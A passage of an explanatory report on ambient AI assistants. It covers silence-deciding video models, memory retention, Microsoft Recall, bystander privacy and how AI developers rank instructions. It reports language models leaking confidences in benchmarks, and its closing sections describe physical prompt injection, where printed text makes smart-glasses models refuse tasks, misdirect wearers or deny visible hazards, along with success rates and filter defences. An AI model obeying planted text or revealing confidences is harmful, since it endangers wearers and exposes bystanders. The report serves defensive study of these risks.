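Comparing pixels works less well on glasses, where every turn of the wearer's head changes the whole image. *Pro²Assist* instead uses a hand detector and an estimate of motion between frames.

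### Models that output silence

Many recent video models have no separate watcher. *Thinking in Streaming Video* (2026) describes the basic scheme, in which the model updates its reasoning as each chunk of video arrives and then either marks itself silent or responds. The model in *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) can output silence as a token, or unit of text. It waits for another frame if silence is the most probable next token, and speaks otherwise.

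An earlier model from the same line of work was designed to be more talkative. According to *MOSS-Video-Preview* (2026), the released code lets the model stay silent only if the probability of silence is at least 0.6. At 0.55, it would have to speak, while the later model would wait. The developers wanted prompt answers, which makes sense when someone has just asked a question. An assistant watching a kitchen all evening should probably favor silence instead.

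Such a model is hard to train because it should stay silent nearly all the time. *LibriSpeech-Real-QA* (2026), which applies the idea to audio, warns that giving every decision equal weight pushes a model toward never speaking. If every training example eventually calls for an answer, the model can instead learn to speak when it shouldn't. In the MOSS-VL data, which contains 2.2 million decisions about whether to speak, 5.1% of samples never include the event the model is meant to respond to.

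*Proact-VL* (2026) describes a model that computes a separate score each second for whether to respond, before writing anything. *Beyond Answering* (2026) describes JoyAI-VL-Interaction as choosing each second between staying silent, responding and delegating.

So far these systems are poor at staying silent. *InteractionBench* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave them questions or standing instructions such as "tell me when the water boils", and scored how promptly they spoke and how well they avoided premature or repeated remarks. The model Qwen3-VL-8B, asked every second whether to speak, scored 77.8 out of 100 for timing and 10.9 for silence. JoyAI's system scored 66.8 and 29.2. In videos where the event never happened, it still spoke 89.9% of the time.

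Randomly deleting replies didn't solve the problem, because it made the systems better at staying silent but worse at timing. The systems also struggled with near misses, such as an action that resembles the one the user asked about but is never completed. In 53 tests, a system had to report real events and ignore near misses, and every open-weight system passed fewer than a third of them. In all of this testing, the user had said what to look for, which an assistant without instructions would also have to work out.

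These models continue to process what they see and hear while they are silent. A model that decides every second whether to speak, and says nothing for an hour, has still interpreted the scene 3,600 times.

### What to keep, and for how long

An assistant should decide separately whether to store what it processes and in what form. A raw recording can be used to answer questions that nobody anticipated, but it also exposes the most. A caption such as "puts the scissors in the second drawer" keeps only what the captioning model described, and a summary covers a longer period in less detail. An embedding is a list of numbers that software can compare with others to find similar images or text. People can't read it, but someone with access to a collection of embeddings and the model that made them could still search for a pill bottle.

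*Vinci2* (Gong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces EgoMemo, an assistant for first-person video that uses most of these forms at once. For recordings lasting days, it writes a caption for every 30-second clip, a summary every five minutes and a broader one every hour. A language model extracts people, objects and relationships from the captions and adds them to a knowledge graph, a network that links each item to the captions that mention it. A third store holds embeddings of selected frames. As each new clip arrives, a reasoning model decides whether to offer help and searches all three stores if it needs more context.

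The system has to store material before anyone knows whether it will be useful. In one example, it detected on the second day that the wearer kept making long recordings on a phone, and suggested ways to streamline this. A habit shows up only across several clips, so the system would have missed this one if it had discarded every clip that didn't call for immediate help.

Gong and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the memory. The scores below are F1 scores from 0 to 100, and "Memory Link" means connecting the present situation to something from an earlier session.

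| Version | All types of help | Memory Link |
|---|---|---|
| Full EgoMemo | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| One level of captions instead of three | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| No search of visual embeddings | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| No search of the caption and summary levels | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| No rewriting of retrieved material into a fuller description | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| No search of the knowledge graph | 6.5 | 0.0 |

GPT-5-mini without this memory scored 4.7 overall and 0.0 on Memory Link. All the scores are low, so small differences between versions don't mean much, but the pattern for Memory Link is fairly clear. Memory did not help with safety alerts, which depend on what is happening now. GPT-5-mini scored 12.5 on them and EgoMemo scored 11.4. A designer who wants an assistant to warn about a knife therefore has little reason to let it keep a week of captions.

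The rewriting step also reduces privacy, because it gives a vision model the original frames along with their captions. The system therefore has to keep pictures as well as text and embeddings. An openly available model writes the captions, but the version Gong and colleagues tested used OpenAI models to index them and reason about them, so much of what the wearer did that day would leave the device as text.

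Purpose could also determine how long the assistant keeps data. It needs the photo of the pan in (d) until someone turns off the ring, and the record of the three spreadsheet errors in (e) until the formula works. Long-term coaching has no clear end, which makes it the hardest kind of help to reconcile with gating.

### Microsoft Recall

The best-known attempt to store unrequested input in a mass-market product is Microsoft's Recall, which takes screenshots on Windows PCs so that users can search them later. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 as an on-by-default feature, according to a timeline by the blogger Voss. The researcher Alexander Hagenah then showed that attackers could extract information from its unencrypted database, and Microsoft paused the launch that June, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*.

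Windows Central's *Anything sensitive is always encrypted* describes a rebuilt version of Microsoft's Recall with encryption, a login check through Windows Hello (which can use a face or fingerprint), and a filter for passwords and card details. Users could also uninstall it. Microsoft released the new version to the public in April 2025, and this time users had to turn it on.

Recall, which Microsoft still labels a preview, periodically takes a screenshot if the screen has changed since the last one. It records no audio or continuous video. Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* states that the computer analyses and stores everything locally, and that Microsoft can't see the screenshots. An icon shows whether Recall is saving, and the user can pause it, delete screenshots, or exclude particular apps and websites.

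Retention is the weaker part of the design. In a guide for IT administrators, Microsoft lists maximum retention periods of 30, 60, 90 or 180 days. If nobody chooses one, Recall deletes nothing until it has used up its allotted space, and then removes the oldest pictures first. That allotment is 25 GB on a computer with 256 GB of storage and 150 GB on one with a terabyte or more. By default, then, how long Recall keeps a picture depends largely on the size of the disk rather than on why anyone might need it.

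In March 2026 Hagenah reported that a program running under the user's own account could still copy Recall's contents after the user had logged in to it. Hagenah had no complaint about the encryption. iTnews reports that Microsoft closed the case in April, replying that the behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall". Microsoft's reply has some logic, because malicious software running as the user can already do a lot of damage, but Recall might also give that software months of screens that the user never chose to keep. Without Recall, it could see only the user's saved files and whatever appeared on the screen from then on.

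Microsoft is testing an alternative to Recall called Context Vault, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* (2026). Users install it separately and add material by hand, and it takes no pictures automatically. This removes most of the risk but loses what made Recall useful, because people would have to know in advance what they will want to find.

### Is processing harmless if the assistant keeps nothing?

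Storage causes most of the trouble in Recall's history, so it is tempting to conclude that an assistant may process anything it likes as long as it keeps nothing and does nothing. The argument for this has three premises:

1. An input can harm someone only if a person learns something from it or an action follows from it.
2. If the assistant deletes the input and everything it inferred, no person learns anything.
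3. If the assistant neither speaks nor acts, no action follows.

If all three are true, processing alone harms no one. The argument fits the simplest devices well, such as a speaker in standby that checks everything the friend says for a wake phrase. It is hard to see how that leaves the friend worse off.

That argument is less convincing when the processing produces new information. Suppose the glasses analysed the friend's voice and walk, estimated the chance of a serious illness before the friend had mentioned one, and then erased the estimate without anyone seeing it. Many people would still object to the examination itself, as they would to a doctor who examined them in their sleep and forgot the result. A defender can reply that nobody has intruded, because a chip doesn't know things as a doctor does. That reply succeeds if privacy protects people only from what others know. But if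 privacy also gives people some say over who or what may examine them, the examination violated the friend's privacy even though the result was deleted.

The premise about deletion also assumes that the assistant actually forgets. Streaming models carry earlier input forward. Both models in LlamaPIE continuously cache their internal state from the conversation to avoid recomputing it, and that state can affect a later whisper even if the assistant stayed silent at the time. An assistant with no saved recording may therefore still have the friend's diagnosis in its working memory. Processing can also require exposing what people said, as when Amazon's early Echo uploaded speech for a server to check.

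People may also change what they do because they think a device is listening. The friend might decide not to mention the diagnosis and so go without support, and the user would never hear the news. This harm can occur even if the assistant stores and does nothing, because it depends on what the friend believes. Even perfect deletion won't prevent it unless the friend knows about the deletion and trusts it. The person at the keyboard can see Recall's icon, for instance, but someone on the other end of a video call can't. How often people would hold back like this in an ordinary kitchen is an empirical question. They might well stop noticing the glasses after a few weeks, but that wouldn't mean they had agreed to them.

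A stricter rule would forbid the assistant from processing sensitive inputs at all, but a filter that discards inputs because of their content has to inspect that content first. Recall's filter can leave a card number out of storage only because software on the computer has already analysed the screen and recognised the number. Similarly, an assistant that promised never to interpret medical conversations would have to interpret a conversation enough to recognise it as medical.

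Some gates avoid this by relying on information other than the content. Recall excludes listed apps by name, so it can leave out a banking app without analysing what the app shows. Switching off a camera in the bathroom doesn't require analysing the picture either. But such rules miss material that turns up in unexpected places. Microsoft warns that parts of an excluded website can still appear in Recall's pictures if another page embeds them or if they show up in the browser's history. Filtering by content would catch more of these cases, but it would require analysing every screen.

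When an assistant has to inspect content, the privacy risk depends heavily on how the check works. A small on-device model that outputs only whether a frame contains a card number, and keeps nothing between frames, leaves very little for an attacker or a curious employee to find. A general model that writes a full description of the scene before discarding it creates the record the check was supposed to prevent, even if that record lasts only a second.

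## Information about people who never agreed to be observed

Someone who switches on Recall mainly puts their own secrets at risk. But the friend in kitchen input (b) is a bystander, someone the assistant perceives but does not work for. The friend didn't buy the glasses or the speaker, never saw a settings page, and may not know that either device is listening.

The friend wanted the user to hear about the diagnosis, but that doesn't necessarily make it acceptable for the user's devices to have it too. The best-known reason for doubt comes from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) argues that surveillance can violate privacy even in public, because each setting has its own norms about what people may gather and pass on.

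### How contextual integrity judges a flow of information

Nissenbaum (2019) states in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that a practice violates privacy when the information flows it generates breach the legitimate norms of their context, and otherwise preserves it. A flow is any passage of information from one party to another. A context is a sphere of social life, such as healthcare, education or friendship, with its own roles, activities and purposes. The same place can host different contexts, as when someone talks with a friend in the kitchen at seven o'clock and takes a work call there at eight.

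A complete norm specifies five things:

- the sender, who passes the information on
- the recipient, who gets it
- the subject, whom it is about
- the type of information, such as a diagnosis, a salary or a grade
- the transmission principle, which is the condition on which it passes, such as "in confidence", "with the subject's consent" or "as the law requires"

A description of how an assistant uses information is ambiguous unless it specifies who receives the information and for what purpose. "The assistant uses health information" could describe a reminder to the patient or a sale to an advertiser.

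Breaching an existing norm counts against a practice, but the practice may still be justified. The evaluator then compares the old norm with the new practice on three points: the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context. Medical confidentiality, for example, protects patients from embarrassment, but it also serves the purpose of medicine, since patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away. The same reasoning can justify disclosure against a patient's wishes, and Nissenbaum allows that doctors may report an infectious disease to health officials even if the patient objects.

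### The diagnosis heard, stored and repeated

Applied to the friend's remark, the five parameters give a different picture at each stage.

| | Hearing the remark | Storing it | Raising it a week later before a third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The friend | The user's device, relaying the friend's words | The assistant |
| Recipient | The user, and any company whose servers process the sound | The user in future, and anyone else who can open the record | A colleague of the user's, say |
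| Subject | The friend | The friend | The friend |
| Type | A diagnosis | A diagnosis, with a date and perhaps the exact words | A diagnosis, or a hint of one |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, between friends | Kept as a searchable record | Volunteered, without the friend's knowledge |

Hearing is the easiest stage to defend. Nissenbaum rejects the idea that overhearing two people always violates their privacy. A speaker that checks sound for its wake phrase and then discards the recording arguably adds no recipient. But if it sends the conversation to a company for transcription, the company becomes a recipient, and friends don't normally share confidences with a company.

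Storage is harder to judge. Friends are allowed to remember what they hear, and some write it in a diary, so the norm can't require the user to forget. But a recording reaches people whom a memory doesn't. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (2025), a survey of assistants that listen in on conversations, notes that recordings may be subject to legal discovery, in which one side of a case can demand the other's records. A reminder to ask how the treatment is going could make the user a better friend, but transcripts that make friends hold back would damage friendship much as leaks damage medicine. That seems a good argument against recording such remarks automatically, but a much weaker one against a short note that the user asks for and keeps on their own device, which is close to a diary.

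Mentioning the friend's diagnosis in front of a colleague would plainly breach the friend's confidence, since nothing about the colleague's role entitles them to know. Even suggesting a low-salt menu could reveal it. If the third person is the friend's partner, the assistant still doesn't know what the friend has told them. Staying quiet does little harm, because the user can always bring the subject up. A private reminder in the user's ear wouldn't breach that confidence, because only the user would hear it and they already know.

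### Where the theory runs out

The conclusion about storage depended on comparing a stored record with a diary, but someone else might have compared it with a hidden tape recorder. Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, criticizes the theory mainly for this dependence on the choice of comparison. New technologies create settings without settled norms, so an analyst has to borrow the norms of an older setting that looks similar, as scholars did when they compared search engines with public libraries. If a practice breaches the borrowed norms, its defender can still argue that it advances the purposes of the setting. Both steps are open to dispute, and Diamantis expects well-funded companies to win most of those disputes in court.

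Diamantis writes about judges, but the objection may be more serious for product design, where the manufacturer chooses the comparison and nobody argues the other side. Diamantis also cites critics who think conscientious analysts could apply the theory to the same facts and disagree, and others who fear that a theory built on prevailing norms overlooks vulnerable people. But Diamantis proposes no replacement and concedes that every other available theory may be worse.

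Nissenbaum grants part of this. She gives existing norms the benefit of the doubt because they presumably reflect a settled compromise among many interests, but acknowledges the objection that they may only reflect what powerful people prefer. She also no longer thinks that an evaluation has to begin with an older practice for comparison, and is increasingly persuaded that the theory needs a sixth parameter for how the recipient uses the information. For example, the company running an ambient assistant could use a stored diagnosis to remind the user about a hospital visit or to choose adverts, and the five original parameters could be identical in both cases.

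The uncertainty is also uneven. It is hard to think of a reasonable comparison that would let the assistant tell the colleague.

### Asking everyone first

A consent-based view doesn't require a search for comparisons. It holds that people are entitled to control information about themselves, and that they do so by agreeing or refusing once they know what will happen. On this view, an assistant may process a bystander's information only if the bystander has agreed. This directly explains what is wrong with covert filming. CBS News' *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses* (2026) quotes a woman who complained, "I had no say."

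The main difficulty is that consent requires understanding. Nissenbaum (2011) argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that clearer privacy policies can't solve this problem, because people can't grasp every relevant fact at the moment they agree. The friend would need to know what the glasses record, what a model could infer from it, who might read it, and how all of that could change with next year's software. Social pressure also makes consent less reliable. A guest at dinner is unlikely to ask the host to take off their glasses, so a "yes" may only mean that refusing felt rude.

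Consent from the people in the room also doesn't cover everyone they talk about. If the friend had mentioned a sister's diagnosis, the information would be about the sister, who isn't there to ask. A strict consent rule would then forbid even a note that the user wrote on request, although people often write such things in letters and diaries. Under contextual integrity, consent is one possible transmission principle. This handles the sister's case better, but it also means that a practice can be acceptable under the theory even if the person concerned would have refused it.

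### "The user could hear it anyway"

A more permissive view is that the friend chose to tell the user, and so has no further say over the tools the user relies on to take in or remember what was said. On this view, the devices collect only what the user could perceive. In support of it, nobody thinks a guest may forbid someone to wear a hearing aid, and an assistant that remembers conversations may be the closest thing to a hearing aid for a user with a failing memory.

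Ambient assistants often pick up things their users don't. A smart speaker keeps listening after the user leaves the room, and a camera captures the label on a pill bottle that the user never noticed. Someone who tells the user a secret, such as a diagnosis, also keeps some claim over what the user's tools do with it. Otherwise, the assistant would be free to post the diagnosis online.

Nissenbaum argues that other customers being able to see what is in someone's trolley doesn't entitle a data broker to collect the contents of everyone's, because the recipient has changed. A camera in a public place also removes reciprocity, since the people it films can't see who is watching them. Smart glasses restore some reciprocity because the person being filmed can see the wearer, but that person still can't see a contractor who reviews the footage.

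### What users and bystanders say they would accept

*Investigating Users’ Preferences and Expectations for Always-Listening Voice Assistants* (Tabassum, Kosiński and colleagues, 2019), the largest relevant study of listening devices, asked 178 people in the United States to put themselves in roughly the friend's place. Each survey participant heard about two minutes of a real conversation recorded in a home, imagined being one of the speakers, and suggested services that an always-listening assistant could offer based on it. For each service, they said whether they would let the assistant use the conversation.

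Participants refused to share the conversation with 47% of the 517 services they had suggested, allowed part of it to be shared with 25%, and allowed all of it with 28%. About 30% of participants refused for every service, and 39% agreed for every one. How useful a service seemed and how comfortable people felt with it predicted their answers better than how sensitive they found the conversation. People who owned a smart speaker were more willing to share.

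This fits contextual integrity reasonably well, and it supports adding use as a parameter, since people care what the information is for. But participants were judging services they had invented and would receive themselves. The friend is equally exposed and gets no service in return, so the 47% refusal rate probably understates bystanders' objections.

*REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice-based memory assistant, reports a smaller survey of 50 people. In it, 64% answered "yes" or "maybe" to a listening assistant that works by consent, while 92% were at least slightly concerned about privacy. The paper concludes that people worry about control over the record rather than about recording itself. The survey can't really show that, because "maybe" may mean many things and the question already assumed that the device works by consent.

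*Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 293 potential bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers of camera glasses in China about six scenes, using scales from 1 to 7. Bystanders were more concerned than wearers overall (5.07 against 4.59). Bystanders were most concerned about strangers recording in a gym (5.46) or a hospital (5.26), but wearers rated the gym recording slightly above neutral for reasonableness (4.17).

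Of the six scenes, a private party with friends was most like the kitchen, and it produced the widest gap in concern between wearers and bystanders, at 0.79 points. A wearer who assumes that friends won't mind is therefore making a common mistake. Bystanders also wanted significantly more protection than wearers would offer when it came to asking for consent beforehand and sharing the footage. Wearers who knew the glasses better were less concerned, but bystanders' concern stayed high regardless of familiarity, so the gap may widen as sales grow.

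Depending on the scene, 65% to 90% of bystanders said they would do something about the recording. More said they would avoid the camera (52% to 80%) than ask the wearer to stop (26% to 51%). In most scenes only 10% to 15% would accept the recording, but 35% would in a work meeting, perhaps because objecting to a colleague is risky. An assistant shouldn't take silence for agreement, especially at work. These are predictions by a highly educated sample, many of whom had never met anyone wearing such glasses, and people often put up with more than they expect to.

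Reuters' *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026) reports that several venues in Britain, including the pub chain Wetherspoon, have restricted smart glasses.

### Whether language models keep a confidence

If the diagnosis ends up in the assistant's memory, a language model will usually decide whether to mention it. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested models using scenarios based on contextual integrity, including some in which one person confides in another and a third becomes involved. In situations where people would have withheld private information, GPT-4 revealed it 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57% of the time. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that models did better when answering questions about privacy norms than when acting as agents. As an agent, GPT-4 leaked sensitive details in about 26% of cases, even when instructed to protect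 privacy.

Those models are several generations old. A later benchmark, *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025), tests conditions closer to those of an assistant with a long memory. It gives a model more than 100 facts about an invented person and a series of tasks, each of which requires some of the facts and makes others inappropriate to share. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts it should have withheld after one task and 9.6% after 40. This rose to 25.1% when the model ran each prompt five times, because it leaked different facts on different runs. Telling models to be careful made them share too little as well as too much.

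Newer models may well have lower rates, but an ambient assistant takes part in so many conversations that even a low rate matters. If it had a 0.1% chance of leaking something in each conversation and took part in 20 conversations a day, it would leak about seven times a year. It also has to work out who is listening, which these written tests don't require. It is safest not to depend on the model's discretion. Ordinary code could block the model's access to anything marked as another person's health information whenever someone besides the user seems to be in the room.

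### Lights, blurred faces and encryption

Google's November 2026 glasses have the most detailed bystander protections of any current glasses from a large company. *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how they work. A light on the front turns on when the wearer takes a photo or video to keep, and sensors should block the camera if someone covers or tampers with the light. When the wearer asks Gemini about the scene, the glasses should redact bystanders' faces before Gemini processes the image. Google keeps these images out of the user's Gemini history, AI training and ad targeting, and encrypts the data on the glasses and in transit. Wearers must agree not to record people without permission, and Google may disable the glasses of anyone who breaks this agreement.

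Pogorelec stresses that the tamper detection and the redaction are design intentions, and advises testing them before allowing the glasses near sensitive material. There has been little chance to test them because the glasses are not yet on general sale.

According to KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem* (2026), a CNN report, redaction applies only to questions for Gemini, not to photos and videos the wearer saves. A light therefore alerts bystanders in a saved video, but they are not blurred. Encryption keeps outsiders from viewing the footage, but the wearer can still watch it and send it to anyone.

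Most of the evidence about indicator lights concerns people's opinions of them. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 41% of bystanders and 35% of wearers thought a light was sufficient. Many said that such lights are too small, hard to see in bright surroundings, or meaningless to people who don't know the product, and 72% of bystanders wanted a sound as well. The survey didn't measure how often people notice a light. Even people who do notice one may be unable to act on it. Juston Payne, a product director at Google, told CNN that an alert can be "weirdly disempowering" because it leaves people wondering what to do. Someone may not feel safe confronting a stranger, or may not want to challenge their boss.

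Automatic masking requires less effort from bystanders. Gao and colleagues describe a test with 16 people in which one such system protected 98.14% of bystanders. At that rate, it would still leave about four faces uncovered on a street with 200 people. *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* (2026) presents a prototype that blurs faces at the moment of capture and reveals them only if the bystander consents. This makes privacy the default, but anyone who wants to appear in a friend's birthday video has to take an extra step. Wang and colleagues found similar trade-offs when they asked ten pairs of researchers and experienced wearers to assess twelve protections. They suggest varying the protection by setting, with visible signals in public places and automatic blocking in sensitive ones. Payne points out that a wearer might evade a location-based block by putting their phone in airplane mode.

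For kitchen input (b), none of this helps much. The diagnosis was spoken, so blurring the friend's face doesn't remove it, and a light that signals photos and video doesn't show whether the microphones are on. Redaction also adds a difficulty. An assistant that can't recognise faces may know that someone has joined the user without knowing who, so it can't tell the friend from the colleague. That limitation is worth accepting to avoid identifying strangers, but it means the assistant should assume that anyone with the user shouldn't hear what was said in confidence.

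### Cases that the law decides

The US federal Wiretap Act generally lets a person record a conversation if they are part of it or if one participant agrees. When a user talks with a friend, the user's own consent is therefore enough under federal law. California requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation, so the same recording could be illegal there unless the friend agrees.

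The result under the federal rule changes once the user leaves the room, as in input (d). If the friend then takes a phone call and the speaker on the shelf records it, the user's agreement doesn't count because they are no longer part of the conversation. The glasses don't create this problem because they leave with the user. A speaker would have to detect when the user has left, or else not store conversations.

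European data-protection law exempts what people do purely for personal or household purposes, which probably covers a user who keeps notes about a friend. The exemption doesn't cover the company that processes the recording, which needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to handle health information. The user can't give that consent for the friend by ticking a box during setup. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption didn't cover a homeowner's security camera because the camera also filmed the public street. For the same reason, it probably wouldn't cover glasses that record continuously on the way to the shops.

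## Instructions the assistant sees or overhears

What the glasses pick up can harm the friend, and it can also mislead the assistant. The leaflet in kitchen input (c) includes instructions for AI systems. Its author wanted any AI that came across the leaflet to read them, so the assistant was in a sense the intended audience, but it still has to decide whether the author is someone it should obey.

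A principal is a party whose instructions the assistant is meant to follow. An instruction has authority if it comes from a principal, however it is phrased. "Turn the heat down" is a command when the user says it to the assistant, but the same words have no authority over the assistant when they come from a television chef or a recipe. A user who tells the assistant "it's a bit loud in here" has given it an instruction without using an imperative.

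### Who counts as a principal

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on whose instructions their models should follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names three kinds of principal for Claude models, which are Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but the ranking isn't strict. Operators can't override certain things that users are entitled to, and an operator who asks for something clearly harmful loses some trust. Which kind of principal someone is depends on their role in the conversation, so an Anthropic employee who writes an operator's instructions counts as an operator. If the glasses in the kitchen ran on Claude, their manufacturer would be the operator and the wearer would be the user.

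Askell and colleagues use "non-principal" for any source of input other than a principal, including other people in the conversation, other AI agents, and "conversational inputs" such as documents, search results and tool outputs. Claude should treat instructions in conversational inputs as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, for example, Claude shouldn't follow them. It should take into account that the email contains them when deciding how to do what its principals want. When one copy of Claude directs others, it should also treat their reports as information.

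Askell and colleagues describe conversational inputs as things that a principal provides or that Claude obtains by its own action, such as a search. A leaflet that comes into a camera's view fits neither description well, but the rule still covers it because it is an input from someone other than a principal.

The assistant should consider people even when they have no authority to instruct it. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, even though it doesn't represent their interests. Similarly, the friend in the kitchen can't give orders to the assistant in the glasses, but it should still care whether it embarrasses them.

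Askell and colleagues also want more caution about instructions that unlock behaviour than about instructions that restrict it. If a user's message includes a request not to swear, supposedly from the operator, Claude can comply without checking the source, since it would do the same if the user asked. An ambient assistant can treat many notices the same way, such as a "no cameras" sign in a changing room. But this works only where doing less is harmless. If glasses that guide a blind wearer go quiet because of the text on a poster, the wearer may walk into an obstacle.

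Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, the online edition, was still the final authority on the company's aims for Claude in late November 2026.

### OpenAI's rules for untrusted data

OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by authority in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, root rules rank highest and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system messages come next, followed by developers, users, and then guidelines that context can override. Quoted text, file attachments, tool outputs, images and audio have no authority by default. A model should treat any instructions in them as information unless someone with authority has delegated some of that authority to them.

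People often delegate authority without saying so. A programmer who asks a coding assistant to add a feature probably wants it to follow the project's instructions file. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list this kind of implicit authority among the changes made that October. The model should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask about any that may be intended but could have serious side effects. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and prominently state the assumption. OpenAI would also trust an instructions file in the current project more than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and would not trust a random web page at all.

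Sometimes a model can't tell where an instruction came from. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article and asks for help with an email about it, but the pasted text ends with a request to forward private information. The model should draft the email, point out the extra request, and send nothing unless the user asks again. In another example, the user tells the model to follow the instructions on a page of the company's internal wiki, but someone has tampered with the page. The model should stop and ask before taking any step that would weaken security, because the authority the user gave the page covers only what the user could reasonably have expected to find there.

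These rules rely on labels that the application attaches to each message before the model receives it. Labeling is easy in a chat window, because anything typed in the box comes from the user. A microphone, however, records the user and the television in one stream of sound. OpenAI's default also gives audio no authority, which, taken literally, would prevent a voice assistant from following any spoken instruction. The application therefore has to decide which sounds count as the user's message, using the same imperfect checks that detect wake phrases and addressed speech. If it labels the television's audio as the user's, the model could obey the television even while following the ranking correctly.

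OpenAI has revised the Spec three times since then. The changes in December 2025 and August 2026 mostly concerned teenagers and the model's account of its own limits. The October 29, 2026 version reorganises the document around five values, updates the ranking of instructions, and adds guidance on how past conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 rules are probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach. Both versions carry a warning that OpenAI's models don't yet fully follow them. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that people can find out how well the models comply only by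 using them.

### Why models follow text they only perceive

Indirect prompt injection is text or speech in the assistant's surroundings that a model obeys although it came from no principal. When someone places the text in a physical setting, such as on a wall or a leaflet, researchers call it physical prompt injection. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, a study of smart glasses, represent a model that can see as

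$$y = f_\theta(q, x)$$

where $q$ is the user's question, $x$ is the image, $y$ is the answer and $\theta$ stands for everything the model has learned. The question and the image enter the same function, and nothing in it reserves $q$ for commands and $x$ for facts. Inside a typical model, the words of the question and the patches of the image become one long sequence of tokens, any of which can influence the answer. Special markers show where the user's turn begins, but those markers are tokens too, and the model respects them only as far as training has taught it to.

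Ordinary software solves a similar problem more cleanly by keeping commands separate from data. For example, a program can send a database its command and a customer's name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command, even if someone typed a command into the name field. Language models have no equivalent way to separate the two. They also need to read the text in a picture, because a wearer who asks for the exit wants the glasses to read the signs.

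An attacker can plant text for the glasses to read without touching them, hacking anything or knowing what the wearer will ask. Glasses that use the camera only on request, as Google's do, will read less planted text than glasses that keep the camera on all day, but people tend to ask for help in the places where a false sign would matter.

### Planted text in front of smart glasses

Li and colleagues tested 12 models, first on digitally altered pictures and then on text they had printed and placed in real indoor settings. For the physical tests, they took more than 200 first-person photos with Meta smart glasses. They counted an attack as successful if the planted text had its intended effect. The six possible aims were to make the model refuse a task, give wrong directions, misjudge a hazard, use offensive language, describe a person unfairly, or give a slanted account of an event.

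The study's summary gives top success rates of 96% in simulation and 60% in real settings, but the rates for some tasks were higher. In well-lit photos taken within two metres, attacks on Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open-weight model, succeeded every time for refusals, directions and hazards. The hazard results are the most worrying because the stairs or obstacle were part of the same scene, so a model that denies they exist has followed a piece of text over what the image shows.

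Bigger models weren't safer. Attacks on hazard judgments succeeded 19% of the time against the smallest Qwen model tested and 100% of the time against a model from the same generation with about ten times as many parameters. This may be because larger models are better at reading small or slanted text and at following instructions, which both help the attacker. Distance mattered more than the other physical conditions, such as lighting and viewing angle. Success against Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 67% at one metre to 29% at two and a half. The researchers also showed that wearers may be unable to notice an attack, for instance if the text is in a language they can't read.

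Li and colleagues then tried a filter that works in four steps:

1. Text-recognition software finds the writing in the image.
2. A language model with 7 billion parameters scores each piece of writing from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a malicious instruction.
3. The filter blurs everything that scores above 0.7.
4. The main model receives the blurred image and answers the user's question.

The table gives success rates in the physical tests before and after filtering, for half of the models and four of the six aims.

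| Model | Refusal | Wrong directions | Missed hazard | Unfair description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% → 15% | 100% → 12% | 100% → 15% | 69% → 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% → 4% | 23% → 0% | 88% → 8% | 77% → 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4% → 0% | 54% → 8% | 0% | 92% → 4% |
| GPT-4o | 35% → 4% | 0% | 62% → 12% | 54% → 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% → 12% | 0% | 62% → 23% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15% → 0% | 0% | 23% → 4% | 0% |

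Nearly all of these rates are whole numbers of successes out of 26, so one trial shifts a result by about four percentage points. That makes the small differences between models unconvincing, but not the large drops. The models are fairly old (OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026), and newer ones may resist better. But Li and colleagues used controlled scenes and fairly obvious text, and they expect future attacks to be harder to spot.

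They don't measure how much the filter reduces usefulness. They describe its effect on normal tasks as limited because it blurs selectively, but concede that aggressive blurring could remove helpful information. That loss could be serious, since safety notices are often written as commands. A filter that mistook "Danger, do not enter" for an attack would hide the warning from the person who most needed it. Raising the 0.7 threshold would keep more real signs readable but let more attacks through, the same kind of tradeoff as with wake phrases. A simpler defence, telling the model to ignore all text in images, would make it ignore every real sign too.

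Their other defence works inside the model. It compares the model's internal representation of the original image with that of the blurred one, patch by patch. Where the two differ unusually, it pulls the original towards the blurred version:

$$\tilde{h}_i = (1-\lambda_i)\,h_i + \lambda_i\,h_i^{\text{clean}}$$

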